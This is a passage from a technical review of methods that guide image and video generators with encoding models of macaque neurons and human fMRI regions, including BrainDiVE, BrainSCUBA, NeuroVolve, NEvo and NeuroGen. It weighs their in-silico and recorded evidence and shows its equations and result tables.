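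∇ log q(x) = ∇ log p(x) + s · ∇r(x).

A program can guide a diffusion model by adding the gradient of the predicted response to each denoising step. The prediction can come from any encoding model, including one for a brain region measured with fMRI.

If the program always moved uphill and added no fresh noise, it would maximize r(x) + (1/s) · log p(x). This has the same form as the older method of subtracting a hand-written penalty, but the penalty comes from a model trained on photographs.

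A choice between two images shows what s does. Suppose an unguided diffusion model produces a photograph of a bird 99 percent of the time and a strange texture 1 percent of the time. The encoding model predicts 20 spikes per second for the bird and 50 for the texture. With guidance, the odds of getting the texture are

(0.01 / 0.99) · exp(30s).

The last column of the table gives the neuron's average response if the encoding model correctly predicts the response to the bird but the texture actually evokes only 15 spikes per second.

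| Guidance strength s | Chance of the texture | Average predicted response | Average actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 25 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 44 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 50 | 15 |

Stronger guidance raises the predicted response and makes the image less natural. If the encoding model is wrong about the texture, stronger guidance also lowers the actual response. The prior protects against such errors only while the guidance is weak. But if the encoding model is right, weak guidance fails to produce most of the available response.

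### Using an encoding model that has never seen noise

The early steps of diffusion involve very noisy images, and an encoding model fitted to responses to clean photographs may respond unpredictably to them. Training it on noisy images would mean showing many of them to the monkeys. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues avoided this by estimating the clean image at each step,

x̄₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ,

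and giving that estimate to the encoding model. If g is the gradient of the predicted response with respect to xₜ, scaled to a length of 1, the guided noise estimate is

ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − λ · g.

The program subtracts ε̃ from the image, so the image moves in the direction of g. The constant λ sets how hard it pushes.

This procedure samples from q only approximately, because the encoding model scores one estimate of the clean image rather than all the clean images that could underlie the noisy one. Scaling the gradient also makes the guidance equally strong whether the predicted response is changing quickly or slowly, so λ does not correspond to a fixed value of s.

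Pierzchlewicz and colleagues chose λ by testing several values. Increasing λ raised the predicted response at first, but the response then leveled off or fell. With the value they used for one type of encoding model, the method failed to produce a satisfactory image for 3 of 90 neurons.

Diffusion guidance was also faster, taking 46 seconds per MEI on one graphics card, compared with 219 seconds for gradient ascent. Speed matters in a closed-loop experiment because electrodes can lose a neuron's signal before the images are ready.

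### Scoring the images on a different encoding model

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared the two methods on two types of encoding model. The Gaussian model used features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and read them out at a fixed location for each neuron. The attention model learned its features from the V4 recordings alone and could read them out from different locations depending on the image, because attention can shift the receptive fields of V4 neurons. It predicted responses to ordinary test images 12 percent better than the Gaussian model.

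The researchers randomly chose 90 neurons whose responses both models predicted well. For each neuron, they synthesized MEIs both by gradient ascent on the pixels, blurring the gradient somewhat, and by diffusion guidance. All the images had the same overall contrast. They then scored the images on separately trained models of the same type and the other type. The table gives the average predicted responses.

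| Model used for synthesis | Model used for scoring | Gradient ascent | Diffusion guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Diffusion guidance did significantly better in every comparison except the first. Its advantage was 19 percent when an attention model scored images made on the Gaussian model, and 24 percent when a Gaussian model scored images made on the attention model.

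These cross-checks can expose the overestimates that a search tends to select. Suppose 1,000 images all evoke exactly 50 spikes per second, and an encoding model's errors vary randomly among them with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 66, which is 16 spikes per second too high. A second model with unrelated errors will predict about 50 for that image, which exposes the mistake. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model will predict about 58, so comparing the predictions reveals only half of the overestimate.

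Checking with a second model therefore reveals more when the two models differ more. All copies of the Gaussian model used the same pre-trained ResNet features, so checking with a second copy would not reveal errors that came from those features. This may explain why diffusion guidance had no clear advantage in the first row of the table. Each copy of the attention model learned its own features, which made the check a stricter test, and diffusion guidance had a 39 percent advantage with that model.

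The same results show that the diffusion prior solved only part of the problem. The Gaussian model predicted an average response of 11.76 to its own diffusion-guided images, while the attention model predicted 6.53. For images made on the attention model, the two predictions were 10.56 and 5.50. At least one model must be badly wrong about each set, even though both came from a diffusion model trained on photographs.

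An image that gets a low score from another model may still be good, because that model's prediction may be wrong. Ren and Bashivan found that encoding models with nearly the same accuracy often predicted quite different responses to individual images, so recordings are needed to tell which prediction is right.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show the diffusion-guided images to monkeys, but they had recordings from an earlier inception loop, which had tested 48 MEIs made by gradient ascent on the Gaussian model. The attention model predicted the neurons' responses to these MEIs and a few control photographs better than the Gaussian model did. This supports the attention model, but the test was somewhat unfair to the Gaussian model, because the search had selected MEIs for which that model predicted high responses.

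The advantage of diffusion guidance for V4 has therefore been shown only in silico. Researchers could test it in vivo by showing the same neurons diffusion-guided and gradient-ascent images made with the same encoding model and matched in contrast. The best natural photographs would be a useful third group, because predicted responses to diffusion images made with weak guidance (λ = 1) were only about as high as those to the best ImageNet photograph.

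### When a natural look is evidence

Weaker guidance made the images more natural, as measured by their Fréchet inception distance to the photographs with the highest predicted responses. Encoding models are usually more accurate for images like those they were fitted to, so if a natural-looking image and an abstract pattern have equal predicted responses, the prediction for the natural-looking image is probably more reliable.

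A natural-looking image from the diffusion model does not show that the neuron prefers natural images, or that every visible detail matters to it. The diffusion model made color images of 256 by 256 pixels, which the program shrank to 100 by 100 pixels and averaged into gray before passing them to the encoding model. This removed much of the fine detail and any difference between colors with the same average. If an image shows reddish fur, the fur's coarse texture may have raised the encoding model's predicted response, but the use of red instead of an equally bright green came from the diffusion model.

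A feature is better evidence about the neuron if it also appears in images made without the diffusion prior. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that the main feature of a neuron's gradient-ascent MEI usually survived in the diffusion-guided version. The feature is therefore unlikely to have come only from the diffusion model, although an error in the encoding model could still produce it with both methods. Comparison with unguided images made from the same starting noise would also help, because they show what the diffusion model adds by default.

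As a further check, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used the diffusion model to reconstruct a photograph, guiding it to match the predicted responses of all 1,244 neurons to that photograph. They then asked 45 people whether the result or an image made by gradient descent looked more like the original. People chose the diffusion-guided image 82 percent of the time. Plausible but invented details can count against a reconstruction because people can compare it with the original. Such details are harder to detect in an MEI, which has no original.

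The prior has an even larger role when the image comes from a written description. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used encoding models of 205 V4 neurons to find, for each neuron, the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, described the photographs and summarized what each group had in common. A text-to-image model, Imagen 4.0, then made new images from prompts based on those summaries. For 96.1 percent of the neurons, the images meant to excite them had predicted responses above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs reached that level for about 10 percent of neurons.

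Generating images from a short description makes it hard to exploit pixel-level quirks of the encoding model, because the description can't convey them. But the same encoding model selected the original photographs and scored the new images. If it wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to striped fur, it will select photographs of striped animals, the language model will describe the stripes, and the new striped images will also score well. Lad and colleagues did not show the images to monkeys. The 95th percentile is also a modest target, since one photograph in 20 exceeds it.

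A summary of a few photographs was enough to generate new images with high predicted responses, which suggests that the summaries captured much of what the encoding model responds to. The images' realism is not evidence about V4, because Imagen would probably have produced a realistic picture from almost any description.

### Testing control in macaque neurons

Recent experiments have tested encoding models by how well they can control neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They recorded from face patches in the IT cortex of two macaques.

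The researchers first fitted encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two versions of the model predicted the responses to other photographs almost equally well. For the five most reliable sites, the researchers then altered 10 photographs in 11 steps each, raising the predicted response from below its value for the original photograph to above it. They made these changes using only the encoding model's gradients, without a generator or diffusion model.

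The monkeys saw the altered photographs the next day. If an encoding model correctly predicts what drives a site, firing should rise steadily from step to step. In one monkey, the correlation between intended and recorded responses averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the other, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308.

This is strong evidence that encoding models with similar accuracy on photographs can differ greatly in how well they control neurons. The evidence comes from only five sites per animal, all in face patches, but the difference was large in both monkeys. The changes made with the adversarially trained network tended to emphasize the contours of faces, while those made with the standard network relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

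Prince and colleagues also synthesized images for which one encoding model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This test is more informative than comparing two models' scores because it shows which model is right where they disagree.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a broader comparison of ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, with recordings from V3, V4 or anterior IT in five macaques. Most networks predicted the responses to photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. This suggests that the advantage of adversarial training is not limited to face patches or to ResNet-50. Together with Ren and Bashivan's results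 in V4, it makes adversarially trained networks a sensible choice for model-guided search.

However, correlation does not measure the size of the effect. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, measured both the size and the precision of control in IT. They extended the 2019 goal of driving one site while leaving others alone, using an encoding model to design small changes to photographs that should shift the activity of a group of sites, typically ten, in a chosen direction.

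If Δ is the change in the sites' responses and û is the intended direction, with length 1, then

intended effect = Δ · û, and side effect = Δ − (Δ · û)û.

Suppose there are two sites and the aim is to raise only the first, so û = (1, 0). If the responses change by (3, 1), the intended effect is 3 and the side effect has a size of 1. If the aim were to raise both, with û = (0.6, 0.8), the same change would have an intended effect of 2.6 and a side effect of size 1.8.

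In one experiment, Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs to raise the firing of three sites, one at a time. At the first site, the original photographs had evoked between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions evoked 514 on average. At the second, the originals had evoked between 78 and 223, and the altered versions averaged 252. At the third, the altered versions averaged only 152, which was below the highest response to an original photograph (164) but well above the response to most of them. Each site's firing rose strongly only when that site was the target.

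Four other experiments in three monkeys tested combinations of sites. The typical intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal variation, about two and a half times the measured side effect on individual images. The encoding model had predicted larger intended effects and smaller side effects. It was better at predicting which directions would be easiest to shift, although its accuracy varied between experiments.

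Gaziv and colleagues also showed monkeys rapid sequences of cropped photographs that imitated how the eyes move around a scene. They tried to make the activity of six sites trace the MIT logo, one column at a time, across 11 sets of altered images. Averaged over 96 crops, the recorded activity formed a recognizable version of the logo.

The altered images in these experiments still looked like ordinary photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues describe most of the changes as nearly imperceptible. Details that a person would hardly notice can therefore cause a large rise in firing. Because the original and altered photographs showed the same object, a researcher would have to study the differences between them to learn what the neurons responded to.

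## BrainDiVE: diffusion images for human fMRI regions

In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), Luo, Wehbe and colleagues applied diffusion guidance to whole regions of the human brain instead of single V4 neurons, using fMRI recordings and a much larger diffusion model than the one used for V4. Their method, BrainDiVE, generates images that an encoding model predicts will strongly activate a chosen part of visual cortex. They first tried it on regions with well-known preferences, such as for faces or places, and then used it to look for finer differences between and within regions.

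### From one neuron to a region

fMRI divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. The BOLD signal rises and falls over several seconds, so the responses to successive images overlap. Researchers therefore fit a model to the signal that estimates how much each image contributed, and this estimate is the voxel's response to the image. Luo and colleagues rescaled the responses so that each voxel had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each session. A response of 1 is thus one standard deviation above the voxel's own average, and a negative response is below average.

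For a region made up of a set S of voxels, the preferred image becomes the one with the highest average response:

x* = argmax (1/|S|) · Σᵢ rᵢ(x),

where rᵢ is the response of voxel i and |S| is the number of voxels.

This image may not produce the strongest response in any single voxel. Suppose half the voxels in a scene-selective region respond at 2.0 to a kitchen and 0 to a mountain, and the other half do the reverse. A mountain seen through a kitchen window evokes 1.4 from both halves. The region's average response is 1.0 to the kitchen or the mountain alone and 1.4 to the window view, so the search returns the window view. If no picture suited both halves, the search would return a kitchen or a mountain and miss the scene that the other half responds to. The same problem exists within each voxel, because the scanner combines the activity of many neurons.

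The result also depends on which voxels the researchers include. Luo and colleagues took the face, place, body and word voxels from a separate localizer experiment, which identifies voxels that respond more to one category than to others. The food voxels came from an earlier study. If the face voxels then yield pictures of faces, that is a useful check on the method but not a discovery, because the researchers chose those voxels for their preference for faces.

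### The encoding model

The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a high-field scanner. Four of them saw 10,000 photographs three times each. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate encoding model for each person, using the roughly 9,000 photographs only that person saw, and tested it on about 1,000 that everyone saw.

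The model uses image features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learns to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Luo and colleagues kept CLIP fixed, scaled each image's embedding of 512 numbers to a length of 1, and fitted only a linear map from the embedding to the voxels:

r̂ᵢ(I) = wᵢ · e(I) + bᵢ, with e(I) = CLIP(I) / ‖CLIP(I)‖.

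Here, I is the image, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset for voxel i. Scaling the embedding made the gradients more stable. It also caps the predicted response at ‖wᵢ‖ + bᵢ, which an image reaches only if its embedding points in the same direction as wᵢ.

Averaging this formula over a region gives w̄ · e(I) + b̄, where w̄ and b̄ are the average weights and offset. Maximizing this average is therefore the same as maximizing one imaginary voxel with the average weights. Two regions with the same average weights would have the same preferred image, even if the voxels were very similar in one region and very different in the other.

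### Guiding Stable Diffusion

BrainDiVE generates its images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than a thousand times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. Earlier methods for human fMRI used BigGAN, whose images mostly show one object, whereas Stable Diffusion can generate scenes such as several people in a street. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed latent code, and a decoder turns the finished code into a picture. Users normally guide this process with a written prompt, but Luo and colleagues left the prompt empty and guided it with the encoding model instead.

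At each of 50 steps, the diffusion model estimates the noise ε in the current code xₜ. BrainDiVE changes that estimate to

ε′ = ε − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ₓₜ [(γ/|S|) · Σᵢ r̂ᵢ(D(x′ₜ))],

where ᾱₜ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the noise disappears, and γ sets the strength of the guidance. The term in square brackets is γ times the region's average predicted response. Subtracting the new noise estimate moves the code toward pictures with a higher prediction.

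This has the same form as the general guidance equation used for V4, with γ as the guidance strength, which Luo and colleagues set to 130. If the procedure sampled exactly from the distribution this equation describes, raising an image's average predicted response by 0.1 standard deviations would make it about 440,000 times as likely. The procedure is only approximate, so the real effect may be much weaker, but the calculation suggests the diffusion prior offers limited protection against errors in the encoding model.

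BrainDiVE takes the gradient at x′ₜ rather than xₜ for the same reason as the V4 method: the code is almost pure noise in the early steps, and Luo and colleagues found that guidance based on it worked poorly. They estimated the final code, x̂₀, with the same formula as the V4 method and mixed it with the current one:

x′ₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) · x̂₀ + (1 − √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · xₜ.

The estimate makes up 99.5 percent of the mixture when ᾱₜ is 0.01, half at 0.75, and only 10 percent at 0.99, because by then the current code is nearly clean. The V4 method used the estimate alone and scaled every gradient to the same length. BrainDiVE does not rescale the gradient, so its guidance is stronger where the predicted response changes faster.

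The gradient and the diffusion model sometimes conflicted. In one run for body voxels, the gradient added an extra arm although the diffusion model had already drawn three normal bodies. In a run for word voxels, the gradient pushed the image toward horizontal words, but the diffusion model warped them. A feature that is missing or distorted in the final image may therefore still raise the predicted response.

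### Five categories

Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each set of voxels and kept the 100 with the highest predicted responses. They compared these with the 100 natural photographs that had evoked the strongest measured responses. A second CLIP-type network then assigned every image to one of five categories. The table gives the percentage that matched the voxels' preferred category.

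| Voxels | Subject 1, natural | Subject 1, generated | Subject 2, natural | Subject 2, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40 | 61 | 45 | 68 |
| Places | 68 | 97 | 79 | 100 |
| Bodies | 49 | 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Words | 30 | 60 | 49 | 62 |
| Food | 78 | 92 | 85 | 95 |
| Mean | 53.0 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 78.8 |

The generated images also had a higher mean than the photographs in the other six people. Across all eight people and five categories, they did worse in only 2 of 40 comparisons, each time by one percentage point.

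Some of this advantage comes from how the test worked. Measured responses are noisy, so some photographs reached the top 100 by luck, while the encoding model's ranking had no measurement noise. The photographs also tend to contain several things. A picture of a family at dinner shows faces, bodies and food, but the classifier could give it only one label.

Images with higher predicted responses did not always match the target category more often. In all eight people, the classifier labeled a larger share of the top 200 images for face voxels as faces than of the top 100. For subject 1, it labeled 78 percent of the images ranked from 101 to 200 as faces, compared with 61 percent of the top 100. The images with the highest predicted responses therefore often contained something that led the classifier to assign another category, perhaps a whole body.

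### Differences between and within regions

Luo and colleagues next compared the fusiform face area (FFA) with the occipital face area (OFA), a face-selective region closer to the back of the brain. They chose this pair because early tests had shown little difference among the place, word or body regions. They then looked for subdivisions within the food region and the occipital place area (OPA) by grouping voxels with similar encoding weights into two clusters.

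For each comparison, BrainDiVE generated 500 images per region or cluster. People then judged which group of top images had more of a given property, or answered that the groups were the same. The table shows the percentage of answers choosing each group, averaged across four subjects' brains.

| Property | Comparison | Natural photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic faces | FFA vs. OFA | 41 vs. 22 | 70 vs. 13 |
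| Animals | OFA vs. FFA | 53 vs. 25 | 59 vs. 18 |
| Abstract shapes or lines | OFA vs. FFA | 30 vs. 16 | 60 vs. 14 |
| Vegetables or fruit | Food cluster 2 vs. 1 | 57 vs. 25 | 72 vs. 10 |
| Colorful | Food cluster 2 vs. 1 | 47 vs. 19 | 72 vs. 11 |
| Indoor scenes | OPA cluster 1 vs. 2 | 80 vs. 10 | 89 vs. 7 |

The results for FFA and OFA fit earlier evidence that OFA responds more to simple features and parts of faces, while FFA represents faces more abstractly. The generated images usually made differences between regions easier to see, but they can also exaggerate them. Suppose one region responds at 1.0 to people's faces and 0.9 to dogs' faces, and another does the reverse. A search for the strongest response would return only people for the first and only dogs for the second, although both regions respond strongly to both.

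The natural photographs are better evidence about the brain because measured responses determined which ones the raters saw. For abstract shapes, the photographs showed a clear difference between OFA and FFA in one person but almost none in two others. The indoor–outdoor split in OPA is more convincing. It was nearly as strong in the photographs as in the generated images, and the two clusters lay toward the front and back of the region in all four people, even though the clustering algorithm had no information about position.

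Even so, most of the photographs were also used to fit the encoding weights that defined the clusters, so the two results are not independent. Testing the clusters on new images would help with this. A clustering algorithm can also divide a region whose preferences change smoothly from one end to the other, and mapping the preference voxel by voxel would help show whether this happened here.

### What category matching can and cannot prove

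Luo and colleagues did not show any of the generated images to people in a scanner, and left this for future work. BrainDiVE's evidence therefore consists of predicted responses and the content of the images. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did measure responses to images optimized for brain regions, but they made those images without a generative model.

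The category results show that the guidance works. The generator and the empty prompt were the same for every region, yet guidance toward place voxels produced images of places, and guidance toward food voxels produced images of food. The difference must have come from the encoding weights, which Luo and colleagues had fitted to measured responses. The encoding model had therefore learned the regions' known preferences, and guidance made the images reflect them.

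A picture can belong to the right category and still be a poor stimulus. A slightly warped face may activate FFA less than an ordinary portrait does, even though the classifier would label both as faces. Category matching also cannot show which details of a face matter to the region, or whether the generated images activate it more than the best photographs do.

The encoding model and the classifier are also both CLIP-type networks trained on captioned pictures from the same web collection, so they probably represent images in similar ways. Suppose both represent dolls and human faces very similarly. The encoding model would predict a strong FFA response to dolls, guidance would produce dolls, and the classifier would label them as faces, even if FFA hardly responded to them. Human raters would notice the dolls but could not tell that the predicted response was wrong.

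Ranking the generated images with the same model that guided them adds to the problem, because it favors images for which that model overestimates the brain response. Ranking them with a separate encoding model that uses different image features would have been better.

The realism of the pictures is also weak evidence, since Stable Diffusion tends to turn any guidance into a recognizable scene. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used gradient ascent on a different brain encoding model to synthesize images for seven regions. The images for FFA matched its known preference, but those for the parahippocampal place area had a consistent look without an identifiable category. By contrast, BrainDiVE's place images matched in at least 94 percent of cases in every person, so the diffusion prior may have helped make them recognizable as places. However,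 Shinkle and Lescroart obtained scene-like images without a generative model, so the choice of encoding model probably also matters. Running one encoding model with and without the diffusion prior would separate the two effects.

### BrainSCUBA: captions for single voxels

The same team then described voxels in words. Luo, Tarr and colleagues (2023), in *BrainSCUBA*, used a similar encoding model, in which the best possible embedding for a voxel follows directly from its weights:

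e* = wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖.

Finding the embedding e* requires no search, but usually no real picture has exactly this embedding. BrainSCUBA therefore replaces e* with a weighted average of the embeddings of two million pictures, giving the most weight to those closest to e*. A captioning network turns this average into a sentence, and Stable Diffusion can turn the sentence into an image.

The captions matched what researchers already knew about the regions. On average across four participants, 89 percent of captions for FFA voxels mentioned people, compared with 5 percent for the parahippocampal place area. Captions also mentioned people for 88 percent of voxels in the temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people's minds. Within the extrastriate body area, the team found two clusters. Captions for one suggested groups of people, and captions for the other suggested close-ups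 of individuals with objects.

The images made from captions matched their categories somewhat less often than BrainDiVE's. For subject 5, the means were 72.0 percent for the caption-based images and 81.6 percent for BrainDiVE's, and nearly all of the gap came from the word voxels. But the caption-based images looked more coherent, with fewer distorted faces and bodies, and took about a tenth of the time to make.

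The team also scored both sets of images with a new encoding model that used a different network, EVA02-CLIP. Both sets had high predicted responses, which makes it less likely that BrainDiVE's images scored well only because of quirks in the original model. However, EVA02-CLIP also belongs to the CLIP family, and the new model was trained on the same brain recordings, so it could share some of the original model's errors.

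BrainSCUBA reports only predicted brain responses to its images. Its captioning network also produces a fluent sentence even when the encoding model describes the voxel poorly. If a voxel responds to a texture or layout that captions rarely mention, the sentence will probably name an object that often appears with that feature. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that language may not capture everything a region prefers.

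### Transformer encoders

BrainDiVE's encoding model summarizes each image in a single embedding, which may lose information about where things are. Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, kept separate features for each of 961 patches of the image. Their model learns a query q for each brain region and compares it with a key kⱼ for each patch j. It then combines the patch features vⱼ as

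Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query. A linear map turns this weighted sum into predicted responses. The query for FFA can give high weight to patches that contain a face, wherever the face appears.

The patch features came from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. For subject 1, the model accounted for 60 percent of the explainable variance in responses to new photographs. A linear model using all the patches reached 56 percent, and one using only DINOv2's single summary of the image reached 38 percent.

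Adeli and colleagues then used their model to guide BrainDiVE. They generated 200 images for each group of regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted responses, which showed the expected categories. This suggests that BrainDiVE's results do not depend entirely on CLIP features. But the researchers again used the same encoding model to guide and select the images, judged the images by eye, and did not show them to anyone in a scanner.

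Hwang, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*, extended the approach beyond the familiar regions. They generated images and selected photographs for small parcels across the cortex, and found parcels that seemed to respond most strongly to combinations of concepts. These results are also predictions, which they present as hypotheses for future fMRI studies.

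Better encoding models still make errors. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) compared several models on the Natural Scenes Dataset. In one part of FFA, the predictions of Adeli and colleagues' model correlated with measured responses at 0.489, compared with 0.388 for a linear model using features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Noise in the recordings would limit even a perfect model to about 0.597. These scores are for natural photographs, and the model may be less accurate for images optimized for high predictions.

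### NeuroVolve: choosing a pattern of responses

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, December 2025) can also lower a region's response or aim for a combination of responses in two regions. It moves the search from the diffusion process to the embedding of a vision-language model called BLIP-Diffusion. An encoding model predicts brain responses directly from the embedding, which is 16 lists of 768 numbers, and gradient ascent adjusts those numbers. The diffusion model draws the picture only afterward, so the program need not calculate gradients through it.

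An image generated from an embedding with a high predicted response may not have a high predicted response itself, so Chen and colleagues scored the finished images with a second encoding model, which used CLIP features and played no part in the optimization. For most people and regions, it predicted stronger responses to NeuroVolve's images than to the best natural photographs. The generated images also matched face, place and word categories more often than the top photographs did, even when an encoding model ranked the photographs. For bodies, the match rates were about equal. Ranking the photographs with an encoding model removes one advantage the generated images had in the BrainDiVE comparison.

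To activate two regions together, NeuroVolve maximizes

½(m₁ + m₂) − ½|m₁ − m₂|,

where m₁ and m₂ are the regions' average predicted responses. This expression equals the smaller of the two responses. An image that evokes 2.0 from FFA and 0.2 from the place area scores 0.2, while one that evokes 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.8, although its total is lower. The search therefore favors images that suit both regions. In practice it produced faces with buildings or other surroundings. When Chen and colleagues asked for a high FFA response and a low place response, the faces appeared against plain backgrounds. The second encoding model predicted changes in the intended directions, but nobody measured the responses of these visual regions to images made for them.

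The measured evidence for NeuroVolve comes from the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. Chen and colleagues averaged encoding models from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and used them to alter 65 photographs with predicted amygdala responses near zero. They made one version of each photograph to raise the response and another to lower it. The versions made to raise it mostly showed faces with strong expressions, while those made to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles.

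Six new participants saw both sets in a scanner, along with the original photographs and the natural photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. The images meant to raise the response evoked a higher response than the originals. Those meant to lower it evoked a lower average response, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

The results are good evidence that NeuroVolve can turn a neutral picture into one that activates the amygdala, even in people whose data did not train the model. But neither set of generated images beat the corresponding natural photographs, so for this purpose, choosing a photograph from a large collection worked about as well as generating an image. Encoding models fitted to each participant might have given generated images an advantage.

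In the scans, NeuroVolve's images also evoked stronger responses than the natural photographs in V4 and nearby areas, whether the images were meant to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Chen and colleagues attribute this to visual properties such as bright colors and textures. Researchers who compare V4's responses to generated images and photographs could therefore mistake an effect of the generator's style for successful optimization.

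### NEvo: evolving videos

Still images cannot show what kind of movement a region prefers. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, July 2026) searches for videos instead, using a genetic algorithm that evolves written prompts. Each prompt is a list of choices, such as the subject, lighting, camera movement and type of interaction. A generator turns the prompt into an image or a two-second video, and an encoding model predicts the target region's response. The best 30 percent of prompts become parents, which exchange parts of their lists, and some choices mutate at random. The program first evolves a still image and then the movement that starts from it.

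Tang and colleagues fitted the encoding model to fMRI responses to short clips, using features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. NEvo's videos showed faces for FFA, scenes for the place area and coherent movement for MT, a motion-sensitive area. The predicted responses to these videos matched or exceeded those to natural videos that evoke strong responses and to the clips researchers use to locate these regions. Movement raised the predicted response above that to a frozen first frame by 0.61 in MT but only 0.14 in FFA, on the model's arbitrary scale.

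Tang and colleagues also tried BrainDiVE's gradient guidance with video. It produced no meaningful videos, and the predicted responses were below the average for natural videos. Searching over prompts avoids this problem because every candidate comes from an ordinary description, but the search can combine only the options the researchers listed.

The team then made videos for small patches of cortex from V1 to the front of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain involved in social perception. Along this path, the videos changed from colorful textures to moving bodies, then to people acting together, then to face-to-face contact. This fits earlier evidence that the pathway represents increasingly social information, but the study used only predicted responses. Tang and colleagues call for neuroimaging experiments to test the videos.

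In another experiment, every video began with the same two stacked discs of modeling clay. Optimizing for MT made the discs slide or oscillate, while optimizing for the back of the superior temporal sulcus added face-like features and coordinated movement. The faces may have come from the generator, because in ordinary footage it is usually people and animals that move in this coordinated way. Showing people the same movements with and without the faces would test whether the region responds to the faces, the coordination or both.

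## Optimized images shown to people

Few groups have measured how people's brains respond to images optimized to excite them. The most complete experiment used NeuroGen, which combines an fMRI encoding model with a version of BigGAN. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) showed six people in a scanner NeuroGen's images and photographs selected from a large collection using the same encoding model. This tested whether the generated images excite the brain more than the selected photographs.

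### One category or a mixture

NeuroGen searches over BigGAN's two inputs, the category label c and the random numbers z, in two steps. It first generates 100 images from every category and averages their predicted responses in the target region:

s(c) = (1/100) · Σₖ r̂(G(zₖ, c)).

It keeps the categories with the highest averages. For each one, it then holds the label fixed and improves z by following the gradient of the predicted response.

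Every NeuroGen image therefore comes from a single ImageNet category. The method cannot blend two categories or draw a subject that no category covers, however strongly the region would respond to it. It can also discard a good category too early. For example, every image in category A might have a predicted response of 1.0, while those in category B range from 0 to 2.0 and average 0.8. If NeuroGen can keep only one category, it keeps A and never finds the images in B with twice the predicted response.

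In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) searched BigGAN without this restriction. They replaced the single label with 1,000 adjustable numbers, starting from a faint random mixture of all the categories. They then used the gradient to adjust the mixture and z together for 30,000 steps. The images for FFA, the parahippocampal place area and the extrastriate body area (EBA) still looked like faces, places and bodies. These images are better evidence for the regions' preferences than a NeuroGen face would be, because the search could blend categories. However, BigGAN's bias toward whole objects still limited the images it could produce.

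Ratan Murty and colleagues fitted the encoding models to responses from four people who saw each of 185 photographs at least 20 times. The models' predictions correlated with a new person's responses at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.77 for predictions by ten researchers who study these regions. They also ran about 3.5 million photographs through the models, and the top 5,000 for each region all belonged to the expected category. To check that the procedure could have given a different result, they repeated it for AlexNet units that had preferred faces in a standard test, and 85 percent of the top images for those units were not faces.

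Ratan Murty and colleagues planned to scan people only if they found an image that contradicted the expected preference, and they found none. But this procedure can miss exceptions. If FFA responds strongly to some object and the encoding model wrongly predicts a weak response, neither the screening nor the synthesis will find that object. They expect the models to do poorly on drawings and symbols. Scanning people while they view a varied sample of images with low predicted responses could reveal such cases.

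We can also know a region's preferred category without knowing what the region detects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks to predict the responses of regions like these, but left the preferred category out of the training images. The networks still mostly preferred that category, so the regions may respond to some general structure that faces or places happen to have.

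### Six people and 480 images

Gu and colleagues built encoding models for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and averaged their predictions into a group model. They targeted three regions, FFA1 (part of FFA), EBA, and VWFA1 (part of an area that responds to written words). For each region, they selected the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses from a set of 72,000, and the 40 with predicted responses closest to average. They then used NeuroGen to make 40 images with high predicted responses and 40 with average ones.

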